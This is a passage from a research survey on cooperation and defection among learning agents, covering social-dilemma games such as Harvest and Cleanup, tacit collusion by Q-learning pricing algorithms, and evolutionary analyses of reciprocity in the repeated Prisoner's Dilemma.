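Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied Harvest and Cleanup in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In Cleanup, the players have to maintain the apple supply. Apples grow in a field, but waste collects in a separate body of water and slows their growth. Once waste covers 40% of the water, no apples grow, and every episode starts in that condition. A player can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but this earns nothing directly and takes time away from collecting apples. A player earns more by staying in the field when enough others are cleaning,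 but nobody earns anything if nobody cleans.

In both games, selfish behaviour rewards the agent immediately and harms the group later. When Hughes and colleagues trained selfish agents in groups of five, the agents failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game.

Restraint in Harvest is not a difficult skill in itself. Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, and it learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. Agents trained in groups began by moving at random, which left plenty of apples, and their total harvest was close to the highest it would ever be. After about 900 episodes, they had become good enough at harvesting to strip the map. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

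The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes because the agents learned to remove one another with the beam, so fewer were harvesting at any time. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in Harvest to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. The early abundance arose only because the agents were too clumsy to overharvest.

### The credit-assignment problem

To learn restraint or cleaning, an agent has to connect the action with the rewards that follow from it. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. It is harder in Harvest and Cleanup because the rewards are delayed, diluted and noisy.

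In Harvest, the reward for eating an apple is immediate, but the harm comes later. Suppose three apples remain near an empty spot and an agent eats one. The agent receives a reward of 1, and the chance of regrowth at the empty spot falls from 5% to 1% per step, so the average wait for that apple rises from 20 steps to 100. The agent never receives a penalty, and its only sign of the harm is an apple that fails to appear. By then it has taken dozens of other actions that could also have been responsible.

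Hughes and colleagues penalised agents for unequal rewards. The penalty increased cooperation when it arrived promptly, but not when it was delayed.

Delayed rewards can make agents look selfish when they are failing to serve their own interests. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a five-player game called Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the player who eats it. A green one gives 2, shared equally among all five players, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and a player who eats a green one later gets a share when others eat the extra green ones. Willis and colleagues found that even a purely selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms. But agents trained with five players from the start ate almost only red ones. They learned the better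 strategy only when training began with one player, who received the full 2 for a green mushroom, and the other players joined gradually.

Dilution means that an agent bears only part of the loss it causes. If eating an apple leaves the group with three fewer apples later and everyone shares the loss equally, each of two agents loses 1.5 apples, more than the eater gained. Each of six agents loses only half an apple, so the eater gains overall. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) gives the general formula for public-goods games, in which a contributor gives up C to produce a benefit B shared among n players. A player gains C − B/n by not contributing, and this gain rises with n.

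Willis and colleagues observed a similar effect in Harvest as they added players. Groups of two to four players kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. Unlike delay, dilution changes the incentive itself, so even a perfect learner would face it.

Noise comes from the other agents' behaviour. An apple is worth 1 to the agent that eats it whatever the others do, but the return on leaving it depends on whether somebody else takes it first. Similarly, an agent that cleans may see fewer apples than before because two others have stopped cleaning. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) approximates the variance of the gradient that an agent estimates from experience as

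variance ≈ σ²(own exploration) + (N − 1) × σ²(each other agent's actions)

where N is the number of agents. To keep the same accuracy, an agent therefore needs an amount of experience that grows with N. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a more extreme example, a simple cooperative game in which the probability of a learning step in the right direction falls exponentially as agents are added. Neither result requires any conflict of interest.

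Researchers can separate these learning problems from the incentive to defect by training every agent on the group's total reward. That removes the conflict of interest, so any remaining shortfall must have another cause. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) compare reward schemes in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine games. In Cleanup, agents had an average return of 0 when trained on their own rewards and 970 when trained on the total. The return rose to 1,780 when each agent weighted a co-player's reward half as much as its own. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to identify which of its actions helped.

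Harvest has a similar problem. Willis and colleagues trained seven agents together with a fully shared reward, and the group still collected fewer apples than one agent did alone. All seven would have been better off if six had stayed away from the apples and let the seventh harvest.

Credit assignment is sometimes harder for defection than for cooperation. In Gathering, agents are rewarded as soon as they collect an apple but benefit only later from removing a rival, so defection is harder to learn. This fits the finding that more patient agents fired at rivals more often.

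### How the environment affects the outcome

Changes to the environment can also determine which equilibrium agents reach, even if the rewards stay the same. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024), two agents played a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Each received 25 if they reached the stag together, an agent that reached it alone received −1, and a plant was worth 2. Yasir and colleagues created eight versions by varying where the agents and the stag started and how the stag moved, and trained independent policy-gradient learners five times in each:

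| Agents' start | Stag's start | Stag's movement | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Towards nearest agent | Hunting and foraging |
| Random | Fixed | Towards nearest agent | Hunting and foraging |
| Fixed | Random | Towards nearest agent | Hunting and foraging |
| Random | Random | Towards nearest agent | Hunting and foraging |
| Fixed | Random | Random | Hunting and foraging |
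| Fixed | Fixed | Random | Almost only foraging |
| Random | Fixed | Random | Almost only foraging |
| Random | Random | Random | Almost only foraging |

Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to greater complexity, by which they mean more randomness. A randomly moving stag is clearly a problem, but the number of random elements does not predict the result. Agents failed when only the stag's movement was random, yet learned to hunt when its starting position was random too.

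Cooperation was still possible in the three versions where agents failed. Yasir and colleagues first trained agents in these versions with no reward for foraging and a small penalty for each step, then restored the original rewards. The agents kept hunting part of the time and earned far more than foragers. Without this initial training, training twelve times as long with better-tuned settings made no difference.

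Fear of an unreliable partner does not explain these failures well. With these payoffs, hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts with a probability above 3/26, or about 12%. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward. This removed any uncertainty about what a partner would do, but the policy did about as badly in the same three versions. The agents had enough incentive to cooperate but did not learn how to meet at a moving target.

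### Do the chosen games bias the record?

Whether cooperation is harder to carry out than defection depends on the game. Cooperation takes more coordination than defection in Wolfpack and the grid-world Stag Hunt, but less in Gathering. In Harvest, a lone agent easily learns the necessary restraint, but a group struggles to. Cleanup is difficult because an agent may have to clean for many consecutive steps before a single apple appears. Willis and colleagues had to start their Cleanup training with a policy that could already clean.

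Researchers have tended to study games in which cooperation is the harder behaviour. Harvest and Cleanup, now standard tests, belong to a class that Hughes and colleagues call intertemporal social dilemmas. By definition, defecting is the best choice in the short term in these games, so the delay in reward always makes cooperation harder. Studying them is useful in practice because fisheries and irrigation systems have the same structure. But failures to cooperate in them are weak evidence about games like Gathering, where defection has the delayed reward.

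The way researchers confirm that a game is a dilemma can add to this bias. Guo and colleagues took their "defectors" from agents trained on individual rewards and their "cooperators" from agents trained on the group's total reward. If the selfish agents had learned to cooperate in some game, the two groups would have behaved alike, and the comparison would not have shown a dilemma. The results also depend on which trained policies and which version of the game researchers use. In the *SocialJax* versions of Harvest, an agent does best to cooperate if all the others do, but Willis and colleagues found that an agent always did better by defecting in their version. Guo and colleagues class their mushroom game as a dilemma, but Willis and colleagues found that Externality Mushrooms did not meet their definition of one.

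Hughes and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the games to force some agents to cooperate or defect. They prevented some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest and took the cleaning beam away from some agents in Cleanup. Both games still qualified as dilemmas after these changes.

But lack of skill cannot explain all of the defection. Pairs of learners also tend to defect in matrix games, where neither move takes any skill. Capable agents can defect in Harvest and Cleanup too. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave language models versions of both games with hidden rules. The models discovered many of the rules, but most teams in the Cleanup version left the cleaning to fewer and fewer members, and every team in the Harvest version eventually exhausted the apples.

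## Do self-interested learners ever find cooperation unaided?

Selfish learners can settle on cooperation even when nobody has changed their rewards. The strongest evidence comes from economists' simulations of pricing algorithms, in which sellers cooperate by keeping prices high. Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion if the sellers never communicate. It harms buyers, but the sellers face the same incentives as players in other social dilemmas.

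### Pricing as a social dilemma

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. When the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the demand for seller 1's product is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

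In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge about 1.473, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.925, the monopoly price. Putting these two prices into the formula gives seller 1's profit in each case:

| | Seller 2 charges 1.925 | Seller 2 charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.925 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.473 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

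This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperating. Buyers pay 31% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive one, and buy 23% less.

Sellers can also choose prices in between. If a rival charges the monopoly price, a seller earns the most, 0.41, by charging about 1.66. Given that option, Calvano and colleagues calculate that grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is above about 0.4. Their main experiments used 0.95, well above that threshold, so cooperation was an equilibrium.

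### What the pricing algorithms learned

Each seller was an independent Q-learner with 15 possible prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It could see both sellers' prices from the previous period, so it had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The sellers began by choosing prices at random, and the share of random choices gradually fell towards zero. Calvano and colleagues ended a run once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. With learning and exploration settings in the middle of their range, runs lasted 850,000 periods on average.

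They measured the result by the profit gain, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. They ran each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule 1,000 times, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Two sellers still cooperated when their costs differed, with a gain of 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's.

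High prices alone could mean that the agents had failed to discover undercutting. To check, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that make cooperation an equilibrium. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the spacing of the 15 prices could account for 12 of those 16 percentage points. Agents with no memory of the previous period also earned little more than the competitive profit. The agents could therefore learn to compete when competing was the only equilibrium.

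Calvano and colleagues also forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the agent 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. No pair learned grim trigger, the strategy of punishing a price cut permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that exploration would sooner or later have set off the punishment and left both agents stuck at low prices.

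These results are very different from those for pairs of policy-gradient learners, which mostly ended in mutual defection. They don't contradict Nisan and Zerah's theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover Q-learners that value future rewards.

### A proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Simulations show that Q-learners can learn to cooperate, but not how. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that two Q-learners that can see the previous round may move from always-defect to Pavlov. On the way, they pass through lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after mutual defection and defects otherwise.

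In the simplest version of the proof, the agents do not explore. Take the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 with a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose both agents have just defected and prefer defecting in every situation.

1. The agents keep defecting, and their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 10, the value of earning 1 a round forever. Their estimate for cooperating in that situation stays where it started, because they never try it. If it started above 10, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both agents switch to cooperating.
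2. The agents are now playing lose-shift, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 19.5, the value of this alternation. They have not yet tried cooperating after mutual cooperation. If their estimate for that started above 19.5, it too becomes the higher one.
3. The agents now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well as after mutual defection, which is Pavlov. They go on cooperating, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 30.

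The route depends on starting estimates that are optimistic, but not too optimistic. Cooperating once with a partner who always defects is actually worth only 9 here, so an agent with accurate estimates would never leave always-defect. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection has to start between 10 and 19.5, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation between 19.5 and 30. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions in simulations, the agents did not reach Pavlov.

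The discount factor must also exceed (T − R)/(R − P), the threshold above which mutual Pavlov is stable. With these payoffs the threshold is one half, because defecting against a Pavlov player gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in the next round.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the agents very probably reach either Pavlov or lose-shift, though lose-shift players cooperate in only half the rounds. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, none of the runs with an exploration rate of 0.2 led to cooperation. The dilemma in these simulations was also mild, since the threshold for the discount factor was only 0.125 and the agents' was 0.6.

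The most restrictive assumption is that the two agents share one Q-table, which holds all their estimates. After mutual defection or mutual cooperation, both agents look up the same entries and, unless one of them explores, make the same move. They therefore switch to cooperation in the same round, and neither is exploited for switching first. With separate tables, one agent might cooperate a round too early, receive 0 and lower its estimate of cooperation's value. Cooperation is hard to find in large part because both agents have to switch together, and a shared table removes that difficulty.

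Bertrand and colleagues call this the major limitation of their analysis. They point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which agents with separate tables kept changing strategy but played Pavlov most of the time. Their own test with neural networks doesn't show whether separate learners would reach Pavlov, because it also used a single network playing against itself. The network first trained against a random player, which gave it optimistic estimates, and then reached Pavlov after about 6,000 rounds of updates.

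Calvano and colleagues' agents had separate tables, so a shared table cannot explain their high prices. The agents started with optimistic estimates, equal to the profit each price would earn against a rival that chose at random. But in the setting studied most closely, exploration updated each estimate about 20 times, which reduced the starting value's share of the estimate to about 3%.

### Three explanations for high prices

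Agents could end up with high prices for at least three reasons:

- **Learned reciprocity.** Each agent has a rule that makes it unprofitable to exploit. It should take this rule with it to a new partner.
- **A convention between two agents.** Their strategies fit each other because they developed together, and neither strategy works with anyone else.
- **Unfinished learning.** The agents would earn more by undercutting but have not found this out. More exploration should bring prices down.

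Unfinished learning is a plausible explanation for high prices, because some algorithms keep them high even when they cannot punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners held back production, which kept prices up. They held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits.

### Learners without memory

Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners that cannot see what happened in the previous round. Their proof covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and a market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. If the agents stop exploring, they can stay forever at any price they both happen to charge. If they keep exploring at a low constant rate, they spend almost all their time at the competitive price in the long run, because a single exploratory move can dislodge them from any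 higher price, while it takes two simultaneous moves to dislodge them from the competitive one.

Cooperation can take a very long time to emerge, however, because the learners explore. A Q-learner values a price by the profit it earns plus the discounted value of the best option afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, its estimate for a price that earns nothing still moves towards 95% of its best estimate, so trying poor prices makes them look much better than they are. When the sellers undercut each other down to one of these overrated prices, it proves to be worth less than they estimated, and both jump back up to a higher price. Each cycle corrects some of the error, but further exploration restores it.

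Xu and Zhao compare the process to a random walk that drifts either towards the competitive price or away from it. The expected time to reach the competitive price grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. When they stopped at least one agent from exploring unprofitable prices, prices became competitive in a reasonable time. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents eventually settled on mutual defection even though defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff only 7% higher than cooperating.

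Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a different way for agents without memory to cooperate, which they call spontaneous coupling. Suppose two such agents are both cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One tries defecting, gets a higher payoff, and starts to defect. Its partner soon does the same, and both now learn that defecting brings a low payoff. Meanwhile they rarely try cooperating, so their estimates of its value remain close to the earlier payoff from mutual cooperation. Both agents go back to cooperating, and the cycle begins again. In this analysis, the agents can spend most of their time cooperating without ever rewarding or punishing each other.

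The cycle exists because the agents update their estimate of the action they are using much faster than their estimate of the action they have abandoned. Banchio and Mantegazza show that agents that update both estimates at the same speed learn to avoid dominated actions, and so defect.

The two papers disagree about whether cooperation of this kind can last. Banchio and Mantegazza approximate learning as a smooth process with a vanishingly small learning rate, in which two agents that start with identical estimates always keep identical estimates. Xu and Zhao argue that because real learning happens in finite steps, the estimates gradually diverge until the agents fall into mutual defection. To support this, they cut the exploration rate in their simulations from 0.1 to 0.00001. The smooth approximation predicts that this would increase cooperation, but cooperation became rarer unless the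 temptation to defect was fairly small.

In both accounts, the agents cooperate because their estimates are wrong, which is good evidence that not every high price reflects learned reciprocity. These accounts explain less about Calvano and colleagues' agents, which lost most of their extra profit when they had no memory.

### An audit of the punishments

Agents with memory may still not learn to reciprocate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched off learning and examined the finished strategies. Their collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, averaged 0.67 within trained pairs.

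They first confirmed the result of the original punishment test. When they forced one agent to undercut for a single period, its partner lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

But the partner also lowered its price in 960 pairs when the forced change was an *increase* to the monopoly price. In 914 pairs, the agents returned to their usual prices or cycle of prices from all 225 possible situations, so they would have returned after any disturbance. Training did contribute something, since pairs with random Q-tables returned only 70% of the time and took almost three times as long.

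Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each agent with a grim-trigger seller that began at a cooperative price. The agent could have kept cooperation going by not undercutting, but 77% of agents undercut within four periods and triggered permanent retaliation. When agents from different training runs played each other, the average collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when the agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

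Last, they calculated each agent's best reply, the most profitable strategy against its training partner. Switching to it would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already playing their best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

That last result seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that both agents were playing a best reply in about half of runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies considered different deviations. As they read the earlier method, it tests whether an agent would gain by changing one move and then returning to its learned strategy. Their own method allowed an agent to change its whole plan. Training length also made some difference. In five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original study, the average gain was 10.4%.

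Retaliation may still have mattered despite the audit's findings. It made a brief price cut unprofitable, and a seller enforcing an agreed price could reasonably react to any departure from it, including an increase. Finding the best deviation also requires complete knowledge of the partner's strategy, which no agent had during training. The results with new partners are stronger evidence against learned reciprocity. An agent with a general rule for rewarding cooperation should have done better with a grim-trigger seller, and two such agents should have done better with each other.

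The evidence fits much better with a convention between two agents that arises partly from unfinished learning. As the agents explore less, they visit only situations close to their usual prices, so their estimates for other situations remain poor. They never try the plans that would exploit their partner, and they don't respond sensibly to an agent they haven't trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200 without training for longer, the collusion index within pairs fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

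Agents that keep learning can partly rebuild cooperation with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Calvano and colleagues also re-matched their agents, but let them continue learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partially recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

The Prisoner's Dilemma may be easier in this respect. Pavlov is the same four-entry rule in every training run, so two Pavlov players from different runs will cooperate within two rounds, whatever moves they start with. A strategy for the pricing market has 225 entries, most of which depend on the history of one particular pair. Strangers who learned the same convention can therefore cooperate in a small game but may not in a larger one.

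### Deep reinforcement learning

Q-tables are slow to learn because each experience changes only one entry. If each period lasts an hour, 850,000 periods take almost a century. Neural networks can learn faster because one experience also changes their estimates for similar situations. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites work by Hettich in which deep Q-networks reached high prices sooner than agents using Q-tables.

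Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained soft actor-critic agents in the same market. These agents use one neural network to estimate the value of prices and another to choose them, and they can charge any price in the range instead of one of 15. After 50,000 periods, or about six years if a period lasts an hour, their profit gain averaged about 30% over 100 runs, far below the 85% that Q-learners reached. Individual runs varied from 10% to 60%.

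Frick then forced single-period price cuts like those in the earlier studies. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. By itself, this is weak evidence of punishment, because the figure had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. At the competitive price, a seller gains nothing by undercutting even if nobody punishes it. The profitable cuts typically gained only a few hundredths of a percent.

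Some of the soft actor-critic agents seem to have learned to respond differently depending on what their partner did. In one pair that Frick examined closely, the agents returned to high prices after a small cut but moved to roughly the competitive price after a large one. Most of the Q-learning pairs in the audit could not have done this, because they returned to the same prices after any disturbance.

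The choice of learning method mattered a great deal. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another policy-gradient method, which reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods. But those agents simply charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have exploited them. Judged by prices alone, they would look like the best cooperators of all. (*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) puts language models in this market, and a later section takes up agents of that kind.)

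Evidence from real markets cannot yet distinguish between the three explanations. Frick describes a study of German petrol stations in which Assad and colleagues found that average profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. This suggests that the algorithms affected each other's prices, but it doesn't show whether they learned by trial and error or how they would have responded to a new competitor. Frick has not yet paired the soft actor-critic agents with new partners, so it is unknown whether their punishments would work outside the pairs that learned them.

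## Once agents cooperate, does the cooperation last?

Most training runs end when the agents' behaviour settles, so they show which outcome the agents reached but little about whether it would survive a disturbance. When a game is likely to continue for many rounds, a population of reciprocators is harder to displace than a population of defectors. But reciprocity can decline while everyone is still cooperating, which makes it easier for defectors to spread.

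### How many reciprocators it takes

Suppose that a large population contains only tit-for-tat and always-defect players, who meet at random to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, the game continues with probability d, which plays the same role as the discount factor γ. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player's expected total for a whole game is:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
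|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 3/(1 − d) | d/(1 − d) |
| Always-defect earns | 4 + d/(1 − d) | 1/(1 − d) |

Against a defector, tit-for-tat earns P − S = 1 point less than always-defect would, because it cooperates once and then defects. Against a tit-for-tat player, it earns (R − dP)/(1 − d) − T more. Tit-for-tat therefore does better on average once its share of the population exceeds

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − dP)/(1 − d) − T]

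which simplifies to (1 − d)/2d with these payoffs. The shares below this threshold are the basin of attraction of always-defect. If the more successful strategy spreads, a population that starts in the basin ends with everyone defecting.

| Continuation probability d | Tit-for-tat share needed |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 1/6 |
| 0.9 | 1/18 |

The threshold falls because a player always loses one point by trying to cooperate with a defector, while the gain from meeting another reciprocator grows with the length of the game. At d = 0.9 that gain is 17 points, so defection would be overturned if just over one player in 18 switched to tit-for-tat, while it would take more than 17 in 18 switching to always-defect to overturn cooperation.

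Reciprocators need even less if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. At d = 0.9, a small cluster of them in a vast population of defectors does better than the defectors if its members play more than one in 21 of their games with each other.

### Do people behave as the calculation predicts?

The threshold also applies to a single player who is unsure about a partner. At d = 0.9, tit-for-tat is the better choice if the player thinks the chance that the partner will reciprocate is above 1/18. Economists have tested whether this threshold predicts how people play.

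Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new randomly chosen partner for every game. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and the experimenters varied R and the continuation probability. The last two columns give the percentage of students who cooperated in the first round of a game:

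| d | R | Basin of always-defect | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

The size of the basin is a poor predictor of cooperation in the first game, but over all games cooperation rises as the basin shrinks, with one exception. The students moved towards the predicted outcome as they gained experience. Where the basin was smaller than one half, first-round cooperation rose from 47% in the earliest games to 71% after about 110 rounds of play. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but the basin was larger than one half, first-round cooperation fell from 31% to 22%. But in three of the nine sessions with a basin below one half, cooperation ended lower than it began.

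Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 32 such treatments from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects. They used regressions to estimate cooperation for a game that is equivalent, after rescaling, to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1:

| d | Basin of always-defect | First game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
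| 0.105 | 1 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 0.06 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In the pooled data, when the basin was larger than one half, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games, even if cooperation was an equilibrium. When the basin was smaller than one half, cooperation depended heavily on its exact size. For example, two treatments had the same continuation probability of 0.875, but a cooperator lost much more to a defector in one of them. By the seventh game, cooperation was 86% in the treatment with the smaller loss, where the basin was about 0.05, and roughly a third in the other, where the basin was about 0.35.

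People seem to learn how likely strangers are to reciprocate. A subject whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with the next one.

Artificial learners may not do as well. About half of the subjects cooperated in their first round, so a group playing a long game usually started well outside the basin of always-defect. The calculation also assumes that players choose between two ready-made strategies, whereas an agent that starts by moving at random must first learn a reciprocal strategy.

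### How reciprocity wears away

Once unconditional cooperators enter the population, tit-for-tat is less secure than the calculation suggests. The two strategies earn the same while everyone cooperates, so their shares can drift by chance. When d = 0.75, two cooperators earn 12 points each per game, while a defector earns 7 against tit-for-tat and 16 against an unconditional cooperator. A lone defector therefore earns more than everyone else once unconditional cooperators make up more than 5/9 of the population.

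Cooperation may recover even after defectors invade. Defectors displace unconditional cooperators faster than they displace tit-for-tat players. The tit-for-tat players can still drive the defectors out if they make up more than a sixth of the population once the unconditional cooperators are gone. Cooperation collapses if drift has left too few tit-for-tat players.

Mistakes speed up the first step. In a very long game, retaliation after errors cuts two tit-for-tat players' average to 2 points a round. An always-cooperate player doesn't retaliate, so it soon returns to mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner and averages nearly 3. Always-cooperate then spreads because it earns more, without relying on chance. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes a population of 100 in which tit-for-tat replaces always-defect, always-cooperate replaces tit-for-tat,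 and defectors then return.

Retaliation can also spread beyond the pair in which it started. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, players had several partners at once and sometimes responded to one partner according to what another had done. One player who always defected eventually caused every tit-for-tat player in the network to defect. When the others forgave a third of defections, cooperation leveled off above zero.

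People seem less prone to this kind of drift, at least over a laboratory session. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey includes 17 treatments for which researchers had estimated or elicited subjects' strategies. In 16 of them, always-cooperate accounted for at most 8% of strategies. Most subjects used always-defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

### Cycles of cooperation and defection

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no strategy with fixed, non-random responses meets this standard, whether it cooperates or defects.

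*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how populations leave both cooperative and defecting equilibria. A strategy that behaves just like the established one spreads by drift, which then allows a third strategy to invade. In a cooperative population, always-cooperate spreads this way and lets defectors invade. In a population of defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat can play the same role. It defects in the first round and then copies its co-player, so it never cooperates with a defector or with another player of its own kind, and it earns exactly what always-defect earns.

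Another strategy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its co-player. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, it loses the first round, but both players cooperate from then on. At d = 0.75, it earns 9 points against suspicious tit-for-tat and 2.25 against always-defect, while two defectors earn 4 each. It can therefore invade once the suspicious players exceed about 26% of the population. Along these two routes, replacing defection with cooperation takes less drift (26%) than the reverse (56%). Other routes exist in both directions, so this comparison alone does not determine how much time a population spends in each state.

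García and van Veelen prove that every equilibrium of a long enough repeated game has such a route out. They also simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and strategies that could grow to any length. Average payoffs repeatedly rose as cooperation replaced defection and fell as defection returned. Since more complex strategies do not prevent these cycles, García and van Veelen argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

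Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, analysed finite populations in which agents could only play always-defect, tit-for-tat or always-cooperate. The populations cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. But in some conditions they spent almost all of their time at tit-for-tat, so most of the cycle was cooperative.

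That result depends partly on the choice of strategies. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that two of the three are cooperative, which gives cooperation an advantage before selection begins. When they included every strategy that responds to the co-player's last move, cooperation still evolved but was somewhat less common.

Mistakes hurt tit-for-tat, but they can also make an equilibrium more secure. Drift occurs because some situations never arise, so how players would respond to them doesn't affect their payoffs. If players sometimes err, every situation arises occasionally, and a strategy that responds poorly to one of them earns less. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history.

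Dal Bó and Pujals (2020) reach a conclusion more favourable to cooperation in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*. They show that when players are patient and make rare mistakes, a large class of strategies keeps a sizeable basin of attraction whatever finite set of strategies it competes with. All of these strategies are forgiving, and those that treat both players alike cooperate.

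### Where defection has the advantage

Cooperation and defection can each give way to the other. For patient players the basin calculation favours cooperation, but defection still has some advantages. A single defector can gain from unconditional cooperators, whereas a reciprocator gains nothing until it meets another player willing to cooperate. In an infinitely large population, as *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* notes, always-defect resists tit-for-tat because a few tit-for-tat players are too small a share to pass the threshold. In the population of 100 described above, a single tit-for-tat player had a 1.3% chance of taking over from defectors, only slightly better than the 1% chance of a strategy with no advantage.

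Defectors also recover from mistakes at once. If one always-defect player cooperates by accident, it loses a point and both players go on defecting. Two grim-trigger players who each defect by accident in 1% of rounds have a 37% chance of getting through 50 rounds without an accident, and the first accident ends their cooperation for good. Generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov repair such errors, but agents have to learn those strategies first. Learning agents are at a disadvantage when errors can end cooperation, because they deliberately try other moves when they explore.

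### Exploration and shared policies

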